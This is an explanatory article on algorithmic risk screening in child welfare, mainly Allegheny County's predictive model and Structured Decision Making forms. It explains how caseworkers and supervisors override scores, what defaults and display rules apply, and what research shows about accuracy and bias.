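# Caseworker discretion and overrides of algorithmic screening in child welfare and social services

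## How do child welfare screening tools work, and who decides?

Child welfare screening tools are paper forms or computer models that estimate how likely a child is to come to serious harm. Hotline workers use them to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, put the number of such reports in the United States at four million a year, concerning about a tenth of the country's children. No agency has the staff to visit all of these families, so hotline workers, or screeners, have to sort the reports, often within minutes. Each report is called a referral and may name several children. Screeners either screen a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one.

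The tools come in two kinds. With a points-based instrument, a worker scores listed risk factors on a form and adds up the points. A predictive risk model is a statistical model, fitted to past administrative records, that computes a score from the records the agency already holds on a family. With either kind, agencies generally leave the final decision to a worker, who may depart from the score. Employment offices and homelessness services have adopted scores with similar discretion for workers. The most studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a predictive risk model that has scored hotline referrals in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since August 2016.

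### One referral, from call to courtroom

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh, the county's main city, calls about two brothers who come to school hungry. State staff first assign the referral to one of two legal categories. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, and General Protective Services (GPS) referrals cover the rest, mainly neglect. (Elsewhere in the country, "CPS" usually means the whole agency.) Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every CPS referral, so the score can affect only GPS referrals, such as this one.

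Most referrals in Allegheny County are GPS referrals. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report a share of 85%, but this is inflated because their sample includes GPS referrals from 2010 onwards and CPS referrals only from 2015. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists 11,751 GPS referrals out of 15,768 in 2017, or about three quarters.

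The screener checks the details with the teacher, adds the other members of the household, and looks up everyone's name in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from about twenty public systems. This takes 30 to 60 minutes. In 2019 between four and fifteen screeners were on duty at a time, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports more than 80 screening decisions a day. Before August 2016 screeners could open the same records, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not tell whether they had looked. When researchers ran the model on those older referrals, they found that the county had screened out one in four of the highest-scoring children and screened in 48% of the lowest-scoring cases.

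The screener must generate a score before anyone can finalise the decision. The score is a number from 1 to 20, except on the highest- and lowest-scoring referrals, where a notice with a default decision replaces the number. The screener then makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. In Allegheny, the supervisor has the formal power to screen a referral in or out, and weighs the call, the records, the score and the screener's view together. Researchers and officials tend to write of "screeners' decisions", which makes the supervisor's role easy to overlook.

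In Larimer County, Colorado, where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a team of about five workers, including at least one supervisor, meets on weekday mornings to hear each allegation read aloud. The team may consult the algorithm's score, and discusses each case until everyone agrees.

If the Allegheny supervisor screens the brothers in, the case passes to an investigator in a regional office, who never sees the score. The investigator visits the home, talks to relatives and teachers, may gather medical information, and must finish within 60 days. The investigator and another supervisor can then open a case, which may lead to monitoring by a social worker or to voluntary or mandatory services. Removing a child from home requires a court order. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the county screened in 44% of GPS referrals between 2010 and September 2019, and in 9% of those a child was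 placed in foster care within three months. The screener who took the call normally hears nothing more about it, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died.

### How the county makes the score

The developers of the AFST started with old referrals whose outcomes they already knew. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes how they built the second version. They took 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child on each referral, and kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. They added 451 variables about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator to each record, including past contact with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services, circumstances at birth, and the allegations in the current call. They fitted the model on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest.

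Fitting a model means finding a weight for each variable. In logistic regression, the method behind the first version, the estimated chance *p* that a child will leave home under a court order within two years is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where each *x* is a recorded fact, such as the number of earlier referrals, and each *b* is its weight. A positive weight pushes the estimate up and a negative one pulls it down. The second version used LASSO, a fitting method that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero; 126 of the 451 variables survived. Race is not among the predictors. The county concedes that others, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it.

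The developers then ranked the estimates and divided them into twenty bands of equal size. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% of referred children, not of all children in the county. The tool scores every child in the household, whether or not the caller named that child as a victim, and the screener sees only the highest score. A family with more children therefore has more chances of a high score. Bands 18 to 20 hold 15% of the child records because the bands are equal in size, but 24% of referrals had a highest score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under.

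Some families get no score. In April 2017, about a tenth of referrals went unscored, and for these the county had only facts such as age, gender and address.

The first version, in use until November 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance of removal if the county screened the child in, and the other estimated the chance of a new referral if it screened the child out. The screener saw only the highest score across both models and all children. Suppose the older brother scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scored 7 and 11. The screener would have seen the re-referral score of 15, although the highest removal score was 12.

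The second version dropped the model that predicted re-referral. High scores on that model could reflect a custody dispute or neighbours who kept calling about the same thing, and screeners did not see these cases as needing investigation. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts referrals will over-represent Black children. The second version also added birth records. It removed public benefits records and most behavioural health fields because the incoming data no longer matched the data used to build the model.

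It also added the current allegation. The developers had left this out because they thought the model was best at assessing long-term risk and the screener could judge the allegation without it. The county added it at screeners' request, saying the change increased their confidence in the score. After an adjustment in January 2019, a third version followed that July. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, date the full implementation of the updated score to 27 October 2019.

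The usual measure of how well the tool ranks children is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who stayed at home. Guessing gives 50%. The developers first reported 77 to 78% for version 1, then found that they had split siblings between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it, which inflated the result. The corrected figure was 70%. Version 2 reached 76%, with 74% for Black children and 77% for others.

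### What a score of 20 means

A ranking doesn't show how large the risk is. The Colorado model is more informative here because it also displays the estimated probability. A child with a score of 1 has a less than 0.5% chance of removal within two years, compared with 14% at a score of 15 and 48% at 20. The risk rises unevenly along the scale, more than tripling between 15 and 20. Grimon and Mills report that workers knew this but seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score in their meetings, not the probability shown in the corner of the screen.

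Allegheny's early figures are similar. About half of the screened-in children whom the first model ranked as highest risk entered foster care within two years, compared with 1% of the lowest-risk cases. A difference that large is useful to an agency that has to choose whom to visit. But a score of 20 is an estimate, and about half the time no removal would follow. A supervisor who screens out a referral with that score is therefore not contradicting a finding that the child is in danger.

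The score also omits some information relevant to the decision. The Colorado model relies mostly on a family's past contact with the agency and does not use the present allegation. Trainers there gave workers two examples. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would probably score low, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation would not legally count as abuse or neglect even if true.

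### Why it is hard to know who was right

Judging whether a score or an override was correct requires knowing whether the child was maltreated. Nobody records that directly, so removal from the home serves as a proxy, but removal is itself a decision that the child welfare system makes. The county replies that a judge orders the placement after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the agency, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent of the County child welfare system". This is only partly convincing, because the judge sees only families the agency has investigated and brought to court. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge valid concerns that such a model predicts "institutionalized or system response rather than the true underlying risk".

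Researchers tested the risk score against hospital records, which the child welfare agency does not produce. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and 1.46 times as high for injuries suggesting abuse. As a check, they also looked at cancer, which a maltreatment score should not predict. The cancer ratio across all children was 1.23, too close to 1 to count as a difference. But for children who were not Black it was 1.68 (confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), about as large as the same group's ratio for injuries suggesting abuse (1.60). Some of the link between scores and hospital visits may therefore come from something other than maltreatment, perhaps how often these families use the hospital. The link with injuries was also weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89). I think the hospital data are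 good evidence that the score tracks real trouble in children's lives, but weaker evidence that it tracks abuse and neglect in particular.

The second difficulty is that evidence is missing for the children the county screened out. No investigator visits them, so nobody learns what a visit would have found, and the developers had to fit the model on investigated children alone. Grimon and Mills note that families in Colorado often never learn that anyone reported them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that under 1% of screened-out children in Allegheny left home within 180 days. Most of these children were probably safe enough at home, but the figure would also be low if harm went unnoticed.

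When an investigated child with a high score stays at home, the score may have been too high, or the investigation may have brought help that made removal unnecessary. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), raise the second possibility for the highest-scoring referrals but cannot confirm it or rule it out with their data.

### Overrides and two ways to go wrong

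An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation or default attached to a score. It can be good or bad. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite tendencies that lead people to handle an algorithm's advice badly.

Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can lead a screener to miss a serious allegation because the score is low (an error of omission) or to send an investigator to a family because of a mistakenly high score, despite what the caller said (an error of commission). Algorithm aversion means disregarding a machine's recommendation even when it is useful, typically after seeing the machine err. Earlier studies link automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and have found algorithm aversion mostly when people predict others' behavior.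 Hotline screening involves all of these conditions, so theory alone gives little reason to expect automation bias more than algorithm aversion.

The override rate doesn't show which tendency is at work, either. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a worker can trust the score as an estimate of risk and still screen the referral out because another investigation has just ended or the allegation is too minor.

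### Where agencies use these tools

In 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas as users of decision aids similar to its own. But Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped its algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California abandoned plans for a predictive tool partly over concerns about racial equity. StateScoop reported in December 2025 that many agencies hesitate to use such tools because they worry that their data isn't clean enough.

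The federal government now favours wider use of predictive models. On 5 March the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the federal agency that funds state child welfare programmes, published the issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). It presents the models as more accurate, more consistent and much less laborious than manual forms, and suggests using them well beyond the hotline, from overseeing open investigations to matching children with foster carers. On 28 May ACF (2026) offered $6 million for states, territories and tribes to pilot such models, saying that the promising trials so far had been at county level and that it wanted to scale them up. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose own results are favourable, warn policymakers elsewhere not to assume, without further evaluation, that Allegheny's results will carry over.

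Most American agencies still assess risk by hand. About two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a family of assessment tools that workers fill in themselves.

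## How do workers override older points-based risk assessments?

Structured Decision Making (SDM) has separate forms for successive stages of a case. The National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), an American non-profit now called Evident Change, developed it. *Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (Scherz, 2011), a field study of a California agency, lists 22 American states as users, along with South Australia, Queensland and New South Wales. Some agencies use an SDM form at the hotline. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, describes how the state's intake tool leads from a preliminary screening decision through "consultative decisions" to a final one.

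Workers score points on a separate form, the family risk assessment, which comes later in a case than the AFST score. A worker fills it in towards the end of an investigation, after meeting the family, and uses it to help decide whether to offer services or close the case. In California, the worker must complete it within 30 days of the first face-to-face contact, after reaching a conclusion about the allegation and judging whether the child is safe now. The risk assessment estimates the chance that the family will come back to the agency's attention in the next year or two.

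### Adding up the points

The form has two scales, one for neglect and one for abuse. Kentucky's practice manual, in *C2.12 Structured Decision Making Safety and Risk Assessments*, explains that neglect and abuse arise from different family dynamics, so a single set of criteria would not work for both. The worker answers every question regardless of what the caller alleged, totals each scale, and takes the higher result as the family's risk level.

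South Australia's version, published by NCCD (2021), has the same cut-offs on both scales. A score from −3 to 1 is low risk, 2 to 4 is moderate, and 5 or more is high. Suppose a worker reaches the last question with 3 points for neglect and 1 for abuse. Answering yes adds one point for neglect and none for abuse, which makes the totals 4 and 1. Neglect is moderate, abuse is low, and the family's scored level is therefore moderate. (The worker does not add the columns together. If that were the rule, this family would have 5 points and be high risk.)

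The worker then turns to the overrides. The South Australian form lists four circumstances that make the final level high regardless of the points:

- a sexual abuse case in which the perpetrator may still have access to the child
- a non-accidental injury to a child under three
- a severe non-accidental injury to a child of any age
- the death of a child, now or in the past, through a parent's or caregiver's abuse or neglect

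If the family in the example has a two-year-old with a non-accidental injury, its risk level rises from moderate to high. It would rise to high even from a score of −3. In the United States, rules like this are called policy overrides. The name is a little misleading, because the agency chose the circumstances in advance and the worker has little discretion beyond judging whether one applies. Allegheny County also attaches a default to its highest scores, but a supervisor there can set it aside.

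If nothing on the list applies, the worker can still make a discretionary override, which moves the family by one level, here from moderate to high, because of something the questions did not capture. California requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval. It also has a fourth level, very high, and its policy overrides place families there.

### What happens when overrides only go up

In California and Minnesota, workers can use a discretionary override to raise the risk level but not to lower it. For example, a worker who thinks the score overstates the danger because a mother has just left a violent partner cannot use an override to lower the level.

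Raising some families to high risk can only add to the number labelled high, so the agency will miss no more future cases than it would have otherwise and will have at least as many false alarms. Whether any extra cases caught justify any extra false alarms depends on which families workers pick.

Figures from NCCD's *SDM Family Risk Assessment Supplemental Item Study* (2017) give a sense of the scale. NCCD followed 8,307 Minnesota families for 18 months after agencies had assessed or investigated them in 2013. Minnesota's form has three levels, and the neglect scale sorted the families like this:

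| Scored neglect level | Families | New neglect report accepted | Neglect confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,808 | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | 4,604 | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| High | 1,895 | 31.6% | 9.1% |

The scale helps predict neglect, but about nine in ten high-risk families had no confirmed neglect in the follow-up period. The high-risk group also contained only about half of the families with confirmed neglect (roughly 172 of 347), because the moderate-risk group is so large.

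If workers raised one in ten of the moderate families, 460 in all, to the high group at random, about 16 of the 460 would later have confirmed neglect. The high group would then contain 54% of future cases, up from 50%, but there would be about 444 more false alarms. If the workers chose twice as well as chance, they would catch about 31 cases with 429 false alarms, and the high group would contain 58 or 59% of future cases.

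An agency that looks only at missed cases will therefore see an improvement even if workers choose overrides at random. A better check is the later rate among the families workers moved from moderate to high risk. A rate above 3.4%, the moderate average, would mean that workers are picking out riskier families from that group. To avoid lowering the high group's average, the rate would have to reach 9.1%, or 2.7 times the moderate average. That is hard to achieve from a few visits, though an agency might reasonably accept a lower rate if it has services to spare and missing a case would mean a badly hurt child.

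The rule that overrides can only raise a risk level probably reflects which mistake agencies fear most. A supervisor told Scherz that if a worker leaves a child at home and something happens, "the finger gets pointed at you". Nobody faces comparable blame for opening an unnecessary case. But fear of blame already pushes workers to raise risk levels, and the rule adds to that pressure when it might have been better to offset it.

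Many upward overrides change little in practice. California bases its recommended response on both the final risk level and the earlier judgement about the child's present safety. If the child is unsafe, or safe only under a plan, the recommendation is to open a case whatever the risk level. If the child is safe, the recommendation is to close at low or moderate risk, and at high or very high risk to refer the family to services or open a case. Workers may raise the risk level by only one step, so a discretionary override changes the recommendation only when it moves a family with a safe child from moderate to high. A move from high to very high does not change the recommendation, although it may mean more frequent contact if the agency opens a case.

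### Does the worker's level predict better?

Most validation work on these forms doesn't address this question. The Minnesota rates above, for example, use the level before any override. That is the right choice for testing the form, but the study therefore cannot show whether Minnesota's workers were right to depart from it. Similarly, *Effectiveness of California's Child Welfare Structured Decision-Making (SDM) Model* (Johnson, 2004) supports the California form's points but does not show whether overrides were right. Among 7,685 families whose workers had completed the form, later maltreatment rose with the score, regardless of race or the size of the county.

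Research on prediction gives a general reason to doubt workers' overrides. *All Unhappy Families* (Bosk, 2015), a dissertation on how child welfare workers use SDM, cites over 100 studies in which statistical models predicted better than clinical judgement. The child welfare studies among them deserve some caution, because the organisation that sells the forms produced the best-known ones. They also compare a formula with a professional's overall judgement, whereas a worker who overrides has seen the formula's result, accepts it for most families, and departs from it for a few because of a particular fact. Workers could be less accurate than the formula on average and still be right about those few families.

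In *The validity and utility of the California Family Risk Assessment*, Johnson (2011) set out to examine how often workers override the form and whether their own assessments predict maltreatment better than the form does. The study followed 7,685 reports from five California counties for two years, checking for further substantiated abuse or neglect. Such a comparison needs both assessments for the same families, which the study had, but it also has two inherent problems.

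When workers can only raise a family's risk level, researchers can see which families a worker thought were rated too low, but not which ones the worker would have lowered. They therefore can't tell how good workers are at spotting false alarms, which may be what a home visit helps with most.

The other problem, which may also affect the Allegheny data, is that a higher risk level can get a family help. If an override leads to drug treatment that prevents another report, the override will look like a mistake. Johnson's 2004 evaluation makes a similar allowance for the form's own scores, linking higher scores to more maltreatment "in the absence of receipt of effective services".

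Confirmed maltreatment, like removal from home, also depends partly on the child welfare system's own decisions. In the Minnesota sample, the agency accepted a new report within 18 months for 26.8% of Black families and 25.5% of white families, but workers confirmed maltreatment for 8.3% of the Black families and 4.5% of the white families. The incidents may have been more serious, or workers may have been readier to confirm them. Either way, checking overrides against confirmed maltreatment partly means comparing one worker's judgment with another's.

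Agencies can also add what workers notice to the form. After a validation study in 2010, Minnesota added questions about the caregiver's mental health and about whether the alleged perpetrator was the caregiver's boyfriend or partner. It then had workers record two more facts that had come up in a review of child deaths: whether a father, stepfather, boyfriend or male roommate looked after a child under three alone, and whether he had a job. NCCD could then test whether these facts improved the classification across thousands of families. Changing the form is slower than an override and doesn't help the family the worker is assessing now, but it lets the agency weight a factor using data rather than a worker's hunch.

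### High risk, case closed

A worker who thinks a risk level is too high can leave the score unchanged and choose a less intensive response than the one recommended. California openly allows this, and the worker records what the agency did and explains any difference from the recommendation. Accepted explanations for not opening a case on a high-risk family include that the parents declined voluntary services and the agency will not go to court, or that community services are already dealing with the main problems.

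Virginia's figures suggest how much discretion there is in deciding whether to open a case after the risk assessment. According to All Virginia News' *In-home services cases opened for 31% of high-risk CPS referrals* (2026), the state's safety score card shows that the agency opened an in-home case for 31% of referrals rated high or very high risk in 2025, up from 23% in 2024. These two risk levels made up a quarter of valid referrals in both years.

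Workers did not necessarily overrule the form in all of the remaining 69% of cases. The card doesn't show how many of those families received other help, such as a referral to a community organisation. The state considers the 31% a shortfall, conceding that "only a small portion of high-risk cases received in-home services", and a state report on child deaths recommends raising it.

A separate state report for the year to June 2025 gives a closer view of what workers thought. It covers family assessments, which end with a finding on whether the family needs services. Workers recorded "not needed" for 1,530 of 3,244 very-high-risk entries (47%) and 4,045 of 7,692 high-risk entries (53%). The report does not define an entry, which could be a child or an allegation, so these are not counts of families. The finding concerns need, not the availability of help, and workers judged that services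 were not needed for about half of the entries at each of the form's top two risk levels.

### Changing the answers

Workers can also override a form without leaving a record of it, by changing answers until the total gives the risk level they want. In the South Australian example, the family scored 4 points for neglect, and one more point would have made it high risk without anyone having to write a reason or approve an exception. Workers can also use this method to lower the risk level, which the official override in California and Minnesota does not allow.

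Workers have little room to adjust their answers to some questions, such as the number of earlier referrals or the age of the youngest child, because these are matters of record. Other questions depend on the worker's reading of the family, and a worker who has already decided what should happen may answer these differently without feeling that they are cheating. One social worker told Scherz, "You use your beliefs and your values when you fill in these tools".

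The clearest evidence that workers deliberately alter scores comes from Illinois, where a study by Lyle and Graham (2000), recounted by Bosk, found that workers inflated risk scores to obtain services for their clients. These workers had learned that high scores led to help, and weren't necessarily disputing the estimate of risk. Inflating a score may be kind to the family in the short term, but it also puts on file a more alarming description of the parents than the worker believes, and the next worker to open the file won't know that.

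In 2015 Bosk could find only two other qualitative studies of how staff used such instruments, neither of them set in child protection. In one, psychiatrists at a maximum-security hospital ignored the risk assessment and relied on their interviews when deciding whom to transfer or discharge. In the other, court counsellors did not use theirs for probation decisions. Ignoring a form has different consequences from falsifying it, because an ignored form is still an honest record.

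SDM gives workers a reason to alter their answers because it attaches fixed points to each answer and a recommended response to each total. This makes decisions more consistent if workers answer straightforwardly, but it also lets them change the recommendation by changing their answers. Scherz studied one California county in 2005 and 2006, drawing on six months of observation and 37 interviews. Alongside its SDM forms, the county used a matrix of sixteen or seventeen categories that workers marked high, medium or low. One worker complained that he could mark every category high and close the case, or mark every one low and remove the child, and his supervisor would sign either way. Workers had no need to manipulate the matrix because their ratings didn't determine the decision.

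Supervisors are supposed to catch manipulated scores, but another worker in the same county said they "just sign off on anything". That is one person's view of one office, but even a conscientious supervisor would struggle, because the supervisor usually hasn't been in the home. One possible check is to compare the form with the worker's own notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* did this with an older risk form, WARM, and found significant discrepancies between the scores and what caseworkers had written about risk in the family. A mismatch alone doesn't prove manipulation, since haste or a badly worded question could also produce it.

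In *The goldilocks problem*, Bosk and Feely (2020) compared how two states had written the SDM risk assessment into policy. They attribute differences in its use partly to the instrument rather than to individual workers, because it combines a statistical estimate with professional judgement and offers very little guidance on how to reconcile the two. On this account, more training in filling out the form honestly would not address this cause. An agency would do better to tell workers what to do when they think a result is too high or too low, and to let them record the disagreement.

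Altered answers also weaken the research on the forms. NCCD tested the Minnesota instrument on the answers workers had recorded, so its "before any overrides" risk level excludes official overrides but includes any hidden ones, which no one can now identify.

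## Who sees the score, and who may override it?

A worker can raise or lower an SDM total by changing an answer. Screeners in Allegheny County have less room to do this, because the AFST takes most of its facts from existing records and nobody on the hotline can alter a score by hand. A screener or supervisor who disagrees with the score can only override it when making the decision. How much effort an override takes depends on what the screen displays and which decision the software has already selected.

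### What appears on the screen

Rittenhouse and colleagues describe three displays. If the highest score on the referral is above 17 and at least one child is aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The default is to investigate, and a supervisor must explicitly approve screening out. If the highest score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the screener sees a low-risk notice without a number. The default is to screen out, but the screener can screen in without approval. On all other referrals, the screener sees the number and there is no default. For example, the screener would see the number for a family with a toddler and a score of 3, or for a family with a score of 19 whose only child is 17.

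The county has changed these rules twice:

| In force | Default to investigate | Default to close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or higher | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score above 17 and a child under 16 | Score below 11 and no child under 12 |
| From October 2019 | Score above 17 and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or below and no child under 7 |

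Accounts differ on two details. County documents, like the notice on the screen, put the age limit for the high-risk rule at under 16, not 16 or under. A footnote by Rittenhouse and colleagues puts the first low-risk cutoff at below 10, but their main text and the county give below 11.

The first version of Allegheny County's screening tool labelled its highest scores "mandatory screen-in", which was misleading because supervisors could always override the screen-in. The county's Department of Human Services says it set the threshold for this label to capture as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse.

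The October 2019 change greatly widened the low-risk rule, which had at first covered only 4% of referrals. Twelve of the twenty score bands can now count as low risk, including some above the middle of the scale. For a family with a nine-year-old and a score of 12, the screener used to see the score but no default decision. Now the screener sees a low-risk notice, and the default is to close the referral.

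### What an override costs

An Allegheny supervisor decides every referral anyway, so requiring a supervisor's approval adds little difficulty in itself. But the supervisor must also reverse the default and justify doing so in writing. On a low-risk referral, somebody also has to reverse the default, but they don't need special approval. Even modest paperwork can matter in a busy office. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged in 2024 that some screeners had told researchers they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with the score.

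In a hypothetical example, a school counsellor calls about a 15-year-old who keeps fighting with his stepfather. The family has a long record and a score of 19, so the screener sees a high-risk notice. The same day, a neighbour reports that two sisters, aged 12 and 14, have been alone for two nights. Their family has almost no record and a score of 6, so the screener sees a low-risk notice. The supervisor estimates a 7% chance that a visit would uncover serious harm in the boy's case and a 12% chance in the sisters' case. She considers missing such harm nine times as bad as investigating needlessly.

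Without any defaults, she would investigate whenever 9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means the chance *p* is above 10%. She would close the boy's referral and investigate the sisters'.

Now suppose the trouble of overriding the high-risk notice counts as half a needless investigation. The expected loss is 9*p* + 0.5 from closing the boy's referral and 1 − *p* from investigating it, so her threshold for him falls to 5%, and at 7% she investigates. Her threshold for the sisters stays at 10% because screening them in takes no extra trouble, and she investigates them too. If the county made overriding a low-risk notice as much trouble, their threshold would rise to 15% and she would close their referral.

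The asymmetry therefore reduces missed harm but adds needless investigations. In 100 referrals like the boy's, it would uncover 7 cases of serious harm and cause 93 needless investigations. By the supervisor's own values, this does more harm than good, since missing 7 cases is only as bad as 63 needless investigations. But she may be underestimating the danger. If the true chance of serious harm is 20%, the rule uncovers 20 cases and causes 80 needless investigations, and by her values missing those 20 cases would be as bad as 180 needless investigations. Making high scores harder to override is a good idea only if supervisors tend to underestimate the risk in high-scoring families, or care too little about missing it.

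The county's record fits the first part of this. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that after the AFST arrived, fewer high-scoring referrals were screened out and followed by a child entering foster care within six months. More were investigated with no removal in that time. As with upward overrides of the SDM form, both changes would appear even if supervisors picked the extra families to investigate at random. However, investigations that confirmed no allegation became less common among high-scoring referrals, so many of the extra investigations probably found something. Among CPS referrals, where the score is not used, unconfirmed investigations became more common, so investigators had not simply become readier to confirm allegations in general.

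Needless investigations also fell at low and medium scores. The low-risk default can explain only a little of this drop, because it was in place for less than a year of the study period and covered few families.

Defaults also have no effect until someone runs the score. In late 2017, Allegheny's screeners were short of staff and facing more calls, and they began sorting referrals into piles of serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before running the AFST. Some referrals in the last pile turned out to be high risk when staff scored them, sometimes a week or two later. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits that it was lucky to notice, and it now monitors how long referrals wait for a score.

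### Why investigators do not see it

Allegheny County does not show the AFST score to investigators, the caseworkers who take over open cases, or the courts. It restricts access partly to limit stigma and partly to prevent the score from influencing findings of maltreatment or decisions to remove a child. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might treat an untidy kitchen as a sign of neglect when they otherwise would not.

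There is also a statistical reason to withhold the scores from investigators. The model learns from past removals. If seeing the scores led investigators to remove more high-scoring children, the tool would seem more accurate than it was, and the next version would learn from removals that the previous one had helped to cause. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services raised a similar concern when it warned of "reinforcing our own system behavior".

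By 2019 the county was reconsidering the restriction because it thought too many high-risk families were still not being offered services after an investigation, or were not getting the right priority. It planned to consider giving the score to the manager who assigns investigations, to help set response times and staffing, and to investigators' supervisors, to help them check that staff had been thorough. It also asked whether the score could replace the risk assessment that the state requires. In 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that investigators and caseworkers still never see the score.

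### Other ways to arrange it

| Place | Who sees the score | What it is for | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Screener and supervisor | Screening, with defaults for many high and low scores | Supervisor, with a written reason to close a high-risk referral |
| Larimer County, Colorado | Screening team, if it chooses to look | Screening, with no default | The team, which must agree on any decision |
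| Northampton County, Pennsylvania | Supervisor | Deciding which cases need closer scrutiny | Supervisor |
| New York City | Neither investigators nor reviewers | Choosing open investigations for extra review | Nobody on the case sees a score to depart from |

In the Colorado trial, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool only after the team had heard the whole allegation. The screen listed a score for each child, with the highest most prominent, whereas Allegheny's screeners see only the highest. Workers faced no consequences for ignoring the tool, but Grimon and Mills found scores in the team's notes for at least 73% of the decisions where one was available. Under the rules, going against the score takes no more effort than following it, because there is no default and every decision must be unanimous. Investigators could not open the tool. They could still have learned a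 score from the team's notes or by having sat on the team, but Grimon and Mills heard of no investigator who consulted one.

In Northampton County, supervisors received the score alongside the standard case records, according to *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026). The supervisors had the power to decide, and they saw the score directly rather than through a screener or team.

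New York City uses its model after screening. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next two years. The highest estimate among the children determines the investigation's rank. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit has time to review about 3,000, so it takes the highest-ranked ones. The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) states that neither this unit nor the investigators see the scores. ACS recently retrained the model and extended it to families on a separate track for child protection cases, which had been taking a growing share of the work.

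The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) also reports that ACS does not tell caseworkers when the model flags a case. But hiding the score achieves less here than in Allegheny, because reviewers who know how ACS fills their list can infer that every family on it ranked near the top. The review can also change what happens to a family. The Markup found that a senior specialist may call a meeting with the investigators and direct them to take further steps, such as interviewing relatives, referring the family to services or consulting the agency's lawyers. The city, however, describes the review as a check for gaps in documentation and practice, and says the tool does not support decisions about services.

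An investigator who does not know about the flag cannot object when it is wrong. Severe harm is so rare that, according to an internal ACS audit obtained by The Markup, the model's predictions about the hundreds of cases it flags are "more likely to be incorrect than correct". A false alarm matters less if it leads only to a second look at the paperwork than if it leads to another round of interviews. ACS has not studied how the reviews affect case outcomes, and says an experiment to test this would not be feasible.

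### Hide it, show it or enforce it?

A notice without a number stops screeners from reading too much into the difference between an 18 and a 19, but it also withholds information from supervisors when they are deciding whether to override. Risk climbs steeply near the top of the scale, at least in the Colorado model, so an 18 and a 20 may call for different decisions. Allegheny's low-risk notice is even less precise because it can represent any score from 1 to 12. The county has considered displaying separate scores for several possible outcomes instead.

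Showing workers the score lets them weigh it against what the caller said, which matters most where the model doesn't factor in the current allegation, as in Colorado. But workers may not use the score. Allegheny requires staff to generate one for every referral, yet in a survey six months after launch, only 11% of screeners said they always used it, and another 28% said they almost always did.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where the leader of each screening team saw a numerical score, with a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high", but no default decision. The score was available only in morning meetings, for technical reasons, so they compared these with afternoon meetings. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals,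 but their decisions on higher-risk ones did not change, and the effect faded over time. The comparison is somewhat weak because the researchers lacked precise records of which meetings had handled referrals before the tool was introduced. Still, it suggests that showing a high score may not be enough to get a family investigated.

The main argument for a mandatory threshold is that supervisors may screen out children who are at high risk. Allegheny County chose defaults that supervisors could override as a compromise, because it worried about giving the score too much power. By 2019 its Department of Human Services thought the defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and was considering a stronger rule. Supervisors were still screening out more than a third of the highest-risk referrals. Many of these concerned older children with long histories whose current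 allegations did not sound like abuse or neglect to staff. Hospital data showed that such children face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm, so the supervisors may have been wrong to think them safe.

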